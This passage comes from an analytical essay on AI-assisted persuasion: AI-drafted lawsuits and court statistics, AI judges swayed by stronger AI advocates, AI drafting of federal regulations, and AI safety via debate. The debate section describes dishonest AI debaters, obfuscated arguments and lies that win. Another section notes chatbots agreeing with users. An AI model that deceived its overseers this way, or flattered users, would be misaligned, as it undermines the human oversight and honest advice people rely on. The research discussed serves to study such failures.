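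Nearly all of the growth came from people bringing lawsuits. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff about doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell slightly. The increase was concentrated in the types of cases that people had often brought without a lawyer before AI, such as civil rights complaints and foreclosure disputes. Patent cases and others that need long expert work changed little. All but six states had more self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

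These cases also make more work for the courts. Each motion, reply, order or hearing adds an entry to the docket, the court's log of a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of that increase came from a rise in the number of cases, but entries per case also rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case rose by 23% when both sides had lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Yet self-represented cases took no longer to finish than they had before the pandemic.

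Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise in 2.8 million federal filings. The share with a self-represented plaintiff went from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Both studies draw on the same federal database, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first, but it does show that the result holds under different choices about which cases to count. The share had been almost flat and then began climbing by about three percentage points a year, with no clear jump when ChatGPT was released, as one would expect if people adopted the technology gradually.

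### How much of the writing comes from AI

Court records do not show who used a chatbot, so researchers have to infer it from the text. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits), 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through the commercial detector Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

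The last figure comes from 36 complaints out of 200, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The sample also includes lawyers' complaints, so the figure isn't the share for people without lawyers. Their complaints are probably underrepresented, because the sample comes from an archive that depends on uploads by attorneys, journalists and researchers.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to relying on a detector at all. Pangram is proprietary, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy did not include legal text. Detectors have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers, and they can miss paraphrased AI text. In one study the commentary cites, paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

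The objection about false alarms is the weaker of these. The 800 older complaints were themselves a test on legal text, and the detector flagged only one. People who speak English as a second language were filing lawsuits before 2023 too, although they may make up a larger share of litigants now. Missed AI text is a more serious problem, because the older complaints contain none and so can't reveal how much the detector misses. If it misses a lot, 18% is too low. (Georgetown Law also describes all 1,600 complaints as coming from self-represented people, which is a mistake.)

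Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026), a study of four state courts, reports that one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which makes it harder for a detector to tell whether AI wrote it.

The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on filings that AI had almost certainly helped to write, since judges had found that they cited nonexistent cases. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like those filings than like ones written before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, the share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Among self-represented litigants, it rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits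 Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. These figures exclude debt-collection cases.

Calibrating on invented citations also has a drawback, because people who file invented cases are probably among the least careful users of AI. Text from someone who checks and rewrites a draft may look quite different. Stanford HAI calls its estimates conservative. Still, 72% is high enough to suggest that using AI is now normal for people who sue without a lawyer in that county.

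### Whether AI brought the cases to court

Even perfect detection of AI use would not show that AI caused the increase, because people who would have sued anyway can also use AI. Georgetown Law argues that Shah and Levy claimed more than their data support. The criticism is fair because, although Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, their conclusion calls the rise "technology-driven."

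Georgetown Law offers two other explanations. One is economic hardship. Household debt and missed payments have risen since 2021, and people who can't pay their bills can't pay lawyers. The commentary points to an earlier surge after the 2008 financial crisis, which it puts at 42% between 2008 and 2012. But Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives an increase of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, and Shah and Levy describe the self-represented share as steady throughout that period. Both figures are well below the 52% growth in the two years to fiscal 2025.

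Other details don't fit the hardship explanation well. People who fall behind on debts mostly end up as defendants, but the growth was among plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fees were waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If poverty were driving the increase, that share should have held steady or risen.

The other explanation is that in 2025 the Trump administration cut back the federal agencies that sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination, which may have left more people to bring their own cases. The cuts could well have added to the increase in 2025, but they can't account for the rise to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended before the administration took office.

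Cohen-Sasson's figures give a rough idea of how much of the increase remains unexplained. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it, so the extra 2,271 make up about 35% of the later total. Cohen-Sasson looked for AI use in 12,842 self-represented complaints in civil rights and a mixed category called "other statutory", where the increase was largest. Each complaint's score depended on how uniform its sentence lengths were, how varied its vocabulary was, and how many words it contained that AI models overuse. The share of complaints with high scores rose by only 9.8 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

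So there were many more extra cases than extra complaints that read like AI. Either the score misses most AI use or many of the extra cases had some other cause. The score quite likely misses AI use, because someone might learn from a chatbot that they have a claim and then write the complaint themselves, or fill in a standard court form that leaves little room for AI prose. The rise in high scores was 13.9 points among freely written complaints and 4.3 points among forms. AI probably explains a good part of the increase, given its timing and the types of case involved, but nobody has measured how much.

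### How the cases ended

A judge tests a claim against the law, which nobody did for the resident's letter on short-term rentals. Judgments are still an imperfect measure of whether a claim is true, because a judge can be wrong, and a true grievance can fail for lack of evidence or because the plaintiff sued in the wrong court. Shah and Levy compared how self-represented cases ended before and after capable AI became available. They looked only at cases that finished within 180 days, to treat old and new cases alike.

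| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of cases has not detectably changed. Georgetown Law interprets the same numbers more favourably, because self-represented people now lose less often and settle slightly more often. Some of the drop in losses reflects the rise in dismissals, which are also bad for the plaintiff. Losses and dismissals together fell from 79% to 76%.

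Cohen-Sasson compared freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release. Judges dismissed 61.1% of those flagged as AI-like and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%). Yet the flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4. A professional-looking complaint appears to have become a poor guide to the strength of the claim, much as a good explanation did in the finance papers.

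Plaintiffs won three of the 47 flagged cases that reached a clear judgment (6.4%), compared with 8.4% of the unflagged ones. Law360 Pulse lists this gap among the signs that AI-drafted filings do worse, but it is almost no evidence of that, because one more win in the flagged cases would have closed it.

The gap in dismissals is more reliable, but it doesn't show that using AI got anyone's case dismissed. People with no earlier case in the sample filed 79.4% of flagged complaints, compared with 70.2% of unflagged ones, and newcomers may make more mistakes with or without AI. Also, a litigant who pastes in a chatbot's draft unchanged is easier to flag than one who rewrites it, so the flagged group may consist of the least careful users, with some careful ones counted as non-users.

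### What a flat success rate can hide

If AI made self-represented litigants' cases stronger, one might expect more of them to succeed. But the people who sue now are not the same group as before, and a change in who sues can cancel out a change in how well they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people used to sue without a lawyer and 20 of them got a settlement. AI then brings in 100 newcomers. All of the following would leave the settlement rate at 20%:

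- AI makes no difference to anyone's chances, and the newcomers' claims are as good as the rest. Each group gets 20 settlements.
- AI helps people who would have sued anyway, so 28 of them settle, but the newcomers have weaker claims and only 12 settle.
- AI does harm, perhaps by burying good claims in bad argument, and only 12 of the original group settle. The newcomers have strong claims that the paperwork used to keep out of court, and 28 settle.

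A steady rate therefore can't show whether AI adds merit to a case, reduces it or has no effect. It is evidence against the simplest fear, that AI has brought in many hopeless claims without helping anyone, because those claims would have lowered the rate. But that evidence covers only cases that ended within six months.

Both kinds of newcomer probably exist. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that AI has removed two filters that used to stop weak lawsuits. One was the sheer work of writing a complaint. The other was the lawyer who would have told the person that the case was weak, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with them. (None of these studies asked litigants how confident they were, so the effect on their own beliefs is a guess based on the experiments described earlier.)

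Both filters also stopped good claims. Nan Zhong, a software manager who is suing universities for discrimination after they rejected his son, approached about 80 lawyers and organisations without finding one to take the case. Some did not want to fight institutions with far more resources, a reason unrelated to the merits of his case. He and his son wrote the complaints with AI, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. A defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about another plaintiff, who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI help, before the court threw out her whole case. He thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

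Cohen-Sasson points out that more people can benefit even if the success rate doesn't change. In Shah and Levy's data, the number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. If most of those plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued, several hundred more people are getting settlements each quarter. But a settlement doesn't prove that the claim was sound. Defendants sometimes settle because fighting would cost more, and AI can raise that cost by producing more filings for them to answer.

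An experiment could separate these possibilities. A court's self-help centre could offer AI assistance to a random half of the people who come in, then follow both groups, including those who decide not to sue. This could show whether AI assistance leads some people not to file hopeless claims, a benefit that no study of filed cases can detect.

### Access for whom

More fundamentally, Georgetown Law objects to describing these lawsuits as a burden, arguing that this blames people for using the only legal help they can afford. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard can matter to people even if they lose, because someone whose claim a judge has dismissed is in a different position from someone who could never get to court. AI has clearly widened what he calls "access to drafting", the ability to produce a complaint that a court will accept, which he distinguishes from access to a remedy.

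Baseless claims still burden the courts, because Congress fixes the number of federal judges and the hours they spend on these claims are taken from other cases. The people who wait longer may well be other litigants without lawyers.

Georgetown Law also reports that companies that file debt-collection suits in bulk in state courts have started using AI. Many of these suits succeed because the defendant, an ordinary person who could not work out how to answer, never responds, and the court rules for the company without testing its claim. An AI that helped the defendant write a reply, even a thoroughly one-sided one, would let the judge hear both sides. The federal figures show little sign of this so far, because the growth was among plaintiffs, but state courts handle over 90% of US civil cases, including most debt suits.

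### When judges get too much argument

Reports about AI in court focus mostly on invented citations, which are as easy to check as invented references in research papers. Focal News reports that Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who worked on the state court study, also worries about unreliable arguments that cite only real cases.

Judges have started to complain about such arguments. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, a civil case in which a self-represented man told her he had used AI to prepare his submissions. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, notes that Griffin did not identify a specific AI error in the ruling. She was concerned about relevance, and described a growing number of long, wordy filings whose legal-sounding language has no connection to established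 principles, along with lists of citations that may have nothing to do with the case. She warned that judges will not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless.

A month earlier, three judges of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal had criticised a family lawyer for what they called "AI slop". *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes their objection to "frivolous, scattershot arguments" and their warning that lawyers and self-represented litigants can easily use AI to produce documents that cause "delay, annoyance, and expense to the other side". The lawyer denies using AI to write court filings, and Griffin only suspected that AI had written some of the material she described. People also filed rambling complaints long before chatbots existed. The rulings are therefore better evidence of what judges find hard to deal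 with than of how much of it comes from AI.

A scattershot filing has a different fault from the resident's letter, which reads well but leaves out the café owners. The filing includes everything that might conceivably help. Both faults can come from asking for every argument in one's favour without asking which ones are any good. An experienced lawyer would normally drop the weak arguments, partly to avoid annoying the judge and partly because Rule 11 applies to each of them.

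The other side can also correct an omission more easily than it can deal with too many arguments. It can supply a missing decisive ruling in a paragraph, but if a filing contains forty bad arguments, it may have to answer all forty, and the judge has to read both documents. A chatbot can write a bad argument in seconds, while refuting it may take a lawyer an hour. Lawyers can use AI to reply, but that adds to the volume of filings, and docket entries are already rising in cases where both sides have lawyers.

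### AI models as judges

Courts could respond by using AI to read AI-written filings. According to Shah and Levy, current guidance prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. They suggest relaxing such rules or creating a new lower court that would rely mostly on AI to sort the simplest cases. The adversarial system would then depend on whether an AI judge can weigh two partisan cases without simply rewarding the better advocate.

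Suttle and Lillis tested this with 15 real disputes from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human appeal judges had disagreed in each case, so a competent lawyer could defend either side. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments in total, covering both sides of every dispute. For each trial, the researchers drew one argument for each party, written by different models, and asked 20 AI judges who should win. Some of these judges were the same model with more or less reasoning.

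Each advocate was equally likely to get either side. If a judge decided purely on the facts and the law, each advocate should therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability by the distance from that half. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* trials against each other, it is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

An advocate who wins 75 of 100 trials gives a score of 50/200, or 0.25, and one who wins them all gives 0.5.

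Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the most persuasive advocate faced the least persuasive, it won 63% of the time before the least persuadable judge and over 90% before the most persuadable. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were generally harder to sway than the large open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

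Some of this influence is legitimate, since a good advocate may raise a point that the other missed, and a judge ought to respond to that. To see how much this mattered, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write a second set of arguments after reading a summary of those made in the real case. If stronger advocates won mainly by finding better points, giving everyone the best points should have narrowed the gap. For the ten large-model judges, the stronger advocate's average advantage changed by less than three percentage points in either direction. This suggests that much of the advantage came from how the advocates made their points, although a stronger model may also get more out of the same summary.

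The cases have no agreed right answer, so the experiment measures how much more persuasive the better advocates were and can't show whether they led the judges towards worse decisions. It also doesn't show that AI judges are worse than human judges, who respond to skilful advocates too. But it suggests that in a court with AI judges, a litigant using a free chatbot could lose a close case to a company with a better model.

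A court could not solve this by picking the judge with the lowest score, because a model that can't follow the arguments, and decides at random or always favours the party it reads about first, would also give each advocate about half the wins. When the advocates had not seen the real arguments, the judge with the lowest average score was GPT-5-nano, a small model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. In further tests, Suttle and Lillis found signs that some models that seemed hard to persuade were failing to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

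## The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with AI

A US federal agency that wants to change a regulation writes the argument for the change, collects objections from the public, answers them and decides whether to go ahead. In a lawsuit, by contrast, the people who argue the case don't decide it. A court can review the agency's decision afterwards, but it looks mainly at whether the agency's reasons hold up. This review is a weaker check if an AI can write respectable reasons for any decision.

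### Why agencies have to give reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency making a rule usually begins by publishing a proposal that explains what it wants to do and why. Anyone may comment, and some proposals attract millions of comments. The agency then publishes a final rule with a detailed justification, often hundreds of pages long, according to Ascher's *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026). Much of that length is the *preamble*, which sets out the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its answers to the comments. The regulation itself may be only a few pages.

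People harmed by a rule can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court's main test comes from a 1983 case about the Department of Transportation, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The department's road safety agency had dropped a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It argued that carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, so the benefits were doubtful. The Court rejected the repeal, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or if its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.

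Courts also consider when and why an agency came up with its reasons. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a reason it found contrived. The Commerce Secretary had said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but records showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

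These rulings allow officials to choose a policy first and write the justification afterwards, as long as they publish the two together. New governments, for example, take office having already promised certain policies. A court can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", but Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, know of no case in which anyone has met that standard. Rulemaking has therefore always involved some conclusions that officials chose in advance.

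### "Good enough" rules

ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported the department's plan in January 2026, based on internal records and interviews with six employees. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, with staff doing the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords, and got a document that looked like a proposed rule. It seemed to give the reasons for a rule but lack the text of the regulation itself.

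The presenter also dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," according to notes of the meeting. "We want good enough." He also said, "We're flooding the zone." He said getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and he wanted proposals to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

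The evidence for Zerzan's remarks is fairly strong, since ProPublica saw the notes. The account of the demonstration relies on attendees' memories. The claim that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration comes from one employee who had been briefed on it.

Neither Zerzan nor the department responded to ProPublica. The *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), a general document about adopting AI, calls the technology a "critical enabler" of the department's mission to advance safety. There is also a reasonable case for speed that doesn't depend on low standards, since regulations can take years to write and a late safety rule can lead to deaths just as a bad one can.

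The presenter expected staff to catch Gemini's mistakes. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". Newer versions of Gemini will probably make fewer mistakes than the one he had in mind, but they will also be better at justifying whatever an official asks them to.

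The U.S. Department of Transportation's new rulemaking procedures, *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (April 2026), accept some delay in return for "higher quality" rules and attribute the department's best work to public input, good data, and sound law and economics. Rules that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year need an extra opportunity for public comment. These procedures fit badly with "good enough", but they don't strictly contradict the 30-day target, which covers only the time to a complete first draft.

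The same document repeats a presidential order requiring officials to identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each significant new regulation. An official who has to find ten will be tempted to ask Gemini for reasons to repeal a rule instead of asking whether the rule works.

### What has happened since

No public record appears to identify the aviation draft or show whether it became a rule. The department's published plans list another use of AI, an agent that sorts public comments and detects their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report. Lawyers who deal with environmental agencies say it has been hard to find out how and why those agencies use AI, as Law360's *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* reports.

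Two advocacy groups have sued for records. Democracy Forward wants documents about the use of AI in deregulation, and Student Defense wants to know whether the Education Department used AI to review and answer public comments. Neither suit asks a court to strike down a rule because AI wrote it.

The closest thing to such a ruling concerns another department's grant conditions, not a regulation. In August 2026, in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a federal court in Washington, DC temporarily blocked new conditions on grants for preventing teenage pregnancy, including a requirement that programmes teach "body literacy". The plaintiffs reported that five of the seven articles cited in the grant notices could not be found as cited. Two of them seemed not to exist. The court called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but it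 did not establish that anyone had used AI. It also had plenty of other grounds for its decision, such as vague terms and evidence that the department had ignored.

The case illustrates the *Chenery* rule that an agency can't replace a weak published explanation with a better one when somebody sues, whether AI or its staff wrote the original. At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a softer reading of the conditions, under which not every programme would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. The judge thought this might be sensible but refused to rely on it, because it came from the lawyer, not the department.

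### A target of half of all regulations

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a leaked plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. The plan proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The AI would draft the documents and lawyers would edit them. Ascher and Lewis report that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposed repeal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or under three hours for a million comments.

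DOGE set the target before anyone had reviewed the regulations, and that alone limits how accurate the review could be. Suppose an agency has 1,000 rules and should repeal 200. A reviewer with perfect judgement who has to repeal 500 will repeal those 200 and 300 that were worth keeping. If the agency should repeal 700, the same target leaves 200 bad rules in place.

DOGE's tool, SweetREX, was created by an economics undergraduate and runs mainly on Gemini. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* reports that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, and reportedly to write all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff had to treat the AI's recommendations as correct unless they justified their disagreement in writing. Agreeing took no effort, so an employee with hundreds of recommendations to review probably accepted some that she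 would have rejected if she had needed to justify agreeing instead.

The promised mass repeals had not happened when Ascher and Lewis wrote about the plan, and they did not know whether it was still active. The government has continued to pursue the idea since the deadline, however. According to Democracy Forward, the White House budget office has rolled out a SweetREX "plan builder" to speed up reviews of regulations. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents, according to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

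### One evidence file and two instructions

In this invented example, the Department of Transportation requires freight trucks to carry a sensor that warns of overheating brakes. One official gives Gemini a file of evidence and types "justify repeal". A colleague gives it the same file and types "justify retention". The table shows how Gemini might use the evidence in each preamble.

| In the evidence file | "Justify repeal" | "Justify retention" |
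|---|---|---|
| The sensors cost operators $90 million a year | Opens with it | Mentions it briefly |
| Brake fires fell from 400 a year to 300 after the rule | Mentions it briefly | Opens with it |
| The average fire does $1.5 million of harm | Uses it | Uses it |
| Fires also fell by 15% among older trucks, which are exempt | Relies on it | Leaves it out |
| Operators scrapped many of the most dangerous exempt trucks in those years | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

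The preamble for repeal argues that fires would have fallen by 15% anyway, from 400 to 340, so the rule prevents only 40 fires a year. Preventing those fires is worth $60 million, which is $30 million less than the sensors cost. The preamble for retention attributes the whole fall of 100 fires, worth $150 million, to the rule and calculates a net gain of $60 million. The arithmetic in both preambles is correct, and every fact in them comes from the file.

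The department needs to know how far fires would have fallen without the rule. The sensors pay for themselves if they prevent at least 60 fires a year (60 × $1.5 million = $90 million), which means that fires would have fallen by no more than 10% without the rule. The scrapping of dangerous trucks suggests that 15% is too high an estimate of that fall, but doesn't show by how much. Neither preamble mentions the scrapping, so neither gives the reader a reason to find out.

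A reviewer who sees only one preamble can still look up the sources, redo the arithmetic and check whether the conclusion follows. If she knows a little about statistics, she will see a problem with the preamble for retention, which compares fires before and after the rule but leaves out what happened to trucks without sensors. The preamble for repeal is harder to fault because it seems to address that problem. To find its weak point, she would need the evidence file or some knowledge of the trucking business.

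She couldn't tell from either text what the official had typed, whether anyone had considered the opposite case, or whether Gemini had written the preamble at all. An official who had weighed the whole file and cautiously favoured repeal might have published something similar, though ideally with a sentence about the scrapped trucks. As with the rival theories in the finance papers, a respectable preamble could be written either way, so having one is hardly evidence that the decision is right.

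Public comment can supply what the preamble left out. A truck safety group might know about the scrapping and write in. The department would then have to answer, and if it ignored the point, a court could find that it had missed an important part of the problem, as it did with airbags. But this depends on somebody outside the department having time to read the proposal. A group with two analysts can examine one proposal properly in a month. If the department publishes ten at once, most of them will get no such scrutiny, and this may be the most worrying thing about flooding the zone. (Judges have the same trouble with long AI-written filings.)

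In the census case, the evidence that the stated reason was contrived came from outside the official explanation. Saved prompts could provide similar evidence. An instruction to "justify repeal" is clearer evidence of what an official wanted than the records of most meetings. It wouldn't prove that the stated reason was false, because the official might have studied the matter first. Agencies can often keep internal drafts and discussions confidential, and they may well argue that the same protection covers prompts.

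### The standards that lawyers have proposed

Courts already require an agency that bases a rule on a mathematical model to explain the model's assumptions and defend them if challenged. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency using a language model should likewise explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. They also read the law as requiring officials to deliberate themselves, and in their view an official who approves an AI-written repeal after 12 minutes has not done so.

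Such standards can be enforced only if people outside the agency know that it used AI. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher recommends that members of the public ask for this information in their comments. Governing for Impact, the policy group where he works, has done so for a proposed rule about federal employees, asking for the prompts, the outputs and what staff did to check them, among other things. In the truck example, a reviewer would know from the prompts alone to go back to the file and look for what was missing.

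*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* adds that officials should avoid prompts that contain the conclusion they want, and ask for serious objections before asking for an answer. Anyone reviewing the output should also see the prompts. Agencies should generate no more text than their staff have time to check, and shouldn't use a model where checking takes as much work as doing the job by hand. For example, a lawyer can check a rule's consistency with one court decision much more easily than its consistency with all of them.

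Officials could easily get around some of this. An official who wants repeal could ask a neutral question ten times and keep the one answer that favours it. Her published prompt would look fine. Only a full log of her prompts and the answers she discarded would show how she chose, so a disclosure rule that covers just the final prompt would be of little use.

SEJ's extract cites Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, as saying that people generally can't tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions, while the law requires reasoned decisions. This seems to me a weaker objection to having a model draft rules than to letting it decide which rules to repeal or which comments people will read. Courts can't see how an official reached a decision either, and they judge the written reasons. If the official has really thought the matter through, it makes little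 difference how the first draft was produced.

No court has yet ruled on these standards, and Ascher calls his analysis provisional. He wrote or co-wrote all three sets of proposals and is a critic of the department's plan. Public Citizen, a consumer group, takes the stricter position that the government should not use AI in rulemaking at all (Skerry, 2026). DOGE's former general counsel, however, has written that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI. If agencies do this, rubber-stamping will be less common than the leaked plan suggested.

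Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, has a simpler worry: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." An official who writes the preamble for repeal herself has to go through the file and will probably come across the scrapped trucks. Even if she leaves them out, she will know that her case has a weakness. If AI drafts the preamble in 20 minutes, perhaps nobody in the department will know about that weakness.

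### Comments that AI writes and comments that AI reads

Members of the public can use the same tools. A truck driver who has seen sensors fail in cold weather could use a chatbot to turn what he knows into a comment that an engineer will take seriously. An agency has to answer a significant point even if only one person makes it. This help could therefore improve a rule, if what the driver says is true.

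A campaign can also use AI to turn one argument into thousands of letters that all read differently. Staff can easily group identical form letters and answer them once, but when every letter has its own wording, it takes more work to notice that they make the same few points. Fake comments don't require AI. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net-neutrality rules were fake. AI mainly removes the repetition that made such campaigns easier to spot.

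Agencies are turning to AI to do that work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool that judges whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral, according to SEJ. The Department of Transportation's tool also detects sentiment. Sentiment is probably the least useful thing to extract from a comment, since the law doesn't require agencies to count supporters and a campaign can easily inflate the count. A list of every distinct argument and piece of evidence, including the lone comment about scrapped trucks, would be much more useful.

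I think the best case for AI in rulemaking is a tool that could reliably produce such a list. No team of officials can read a million comments closely, so some good objections must already go unnoticed. The National Academy of Public Administration argues that similar text analysis could show officials where rules duplicate each other and help people find the parts of a proposal that concern them. A model could make officials' beliefs more accurate by finding objections before the decision, but not by writing the preamble afterwards.

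An incomplete list could do harm, because officials might think they had seen everything. Courts have warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach an agency's duty to consider comments. Ascher suggests testing the tools on past rulemakings by comparing their summaries with what the agency's own staff found at the time. Testers could also use rulemakings where courts later struck down the rule because the agency had ignored an objection, and check whether the tool lists that objection.

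There seems to be no published evidence yet that AI makes rules better or worse, either by drafting them or by reading comments. The figures that supporters cite, DOGE's projected saving of 93% of working hours and Zerzan's target of 20 minutes, are about effort and speed. Counting how often AI-assisted rules lose in court would take years and could mislead, since a better-written preamble may help a bad rule survive. It would be more informative to give two teams the evidence file from an old rulemaking, let only one use AI, and have people who know how the rule turned out count what each team missed.

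## Two AI systems debating before a human judge

Each preamble about truck brakes would have been easier to fault with the other beside it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this kind of opposition to train AI. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most useful true things, and training rewards only that system. The aim was to let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

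### Why a lie should be harder to defend

The proposal depends on the claim that, in such a contest, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, recommends Alaska. The other, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The user might never have thought of passports, but now has to judge only the last point in dispute.

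A mathematical example shows why this could work even when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. Suppose the judge can't count the prime numbers up to 1,048,576 (2²⁰), and Alice states how many there are. She must also state how many are in each half of that range, and the two figures must add up to her total. If her total is false, at least one of those figures is false too, and Bob points to it. She then has to split that half the same way. After 20 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check that. If Alice told the truth, Bob has no false figure to point to.

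In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time can settle the problems in a class called NP by checking a finished proof. Irving and colleagues show that the same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can settle the problems in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger.

Few real disputes can be divided so neatly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a flawed case and the opponent can only guess where the flaw is. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that on a question such as which of two immigration policies is better, misleading arguments may let "a compelling lie" win. Irving and colleagues themselves worried that judges might just believe what they already thought.

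In the original design, both systems may choose the same answer if they rate it as correct, so neither has to lie. Most experiments since then have assigned one debater a true answer and the other a false one. This makes the results easier to score, but it puts one of the two in the position of an assistant with a *supplied conclusion*.

### One adviser with an assigned answer

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for a single assigned answer and the judge may question it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced the format in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time to imitate the worst case of a common training method, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. In that worst case, the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, so the model learns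 only to sound right.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. The resemblance is closest when somebody has fixed the answer beforehand. An assistant that would write just as willingly for or against a ban on short-term rentals is a consultant, and the resident's request assigns its side, as the coin toss does in the experiments. Unlike the judges in those experiments, the resident picked the side herself.

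Persuasive skill alone can't make consultancy accurate. If judges side with the consultant in a share *s* of cases, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy is

½*s* + ½(1 − *s*) = ½,

whatever the value of *s*. They can do better than a coin toss only if they believe the consultant more often when it is right.

### What 507 people made of ten unfamiliar topics

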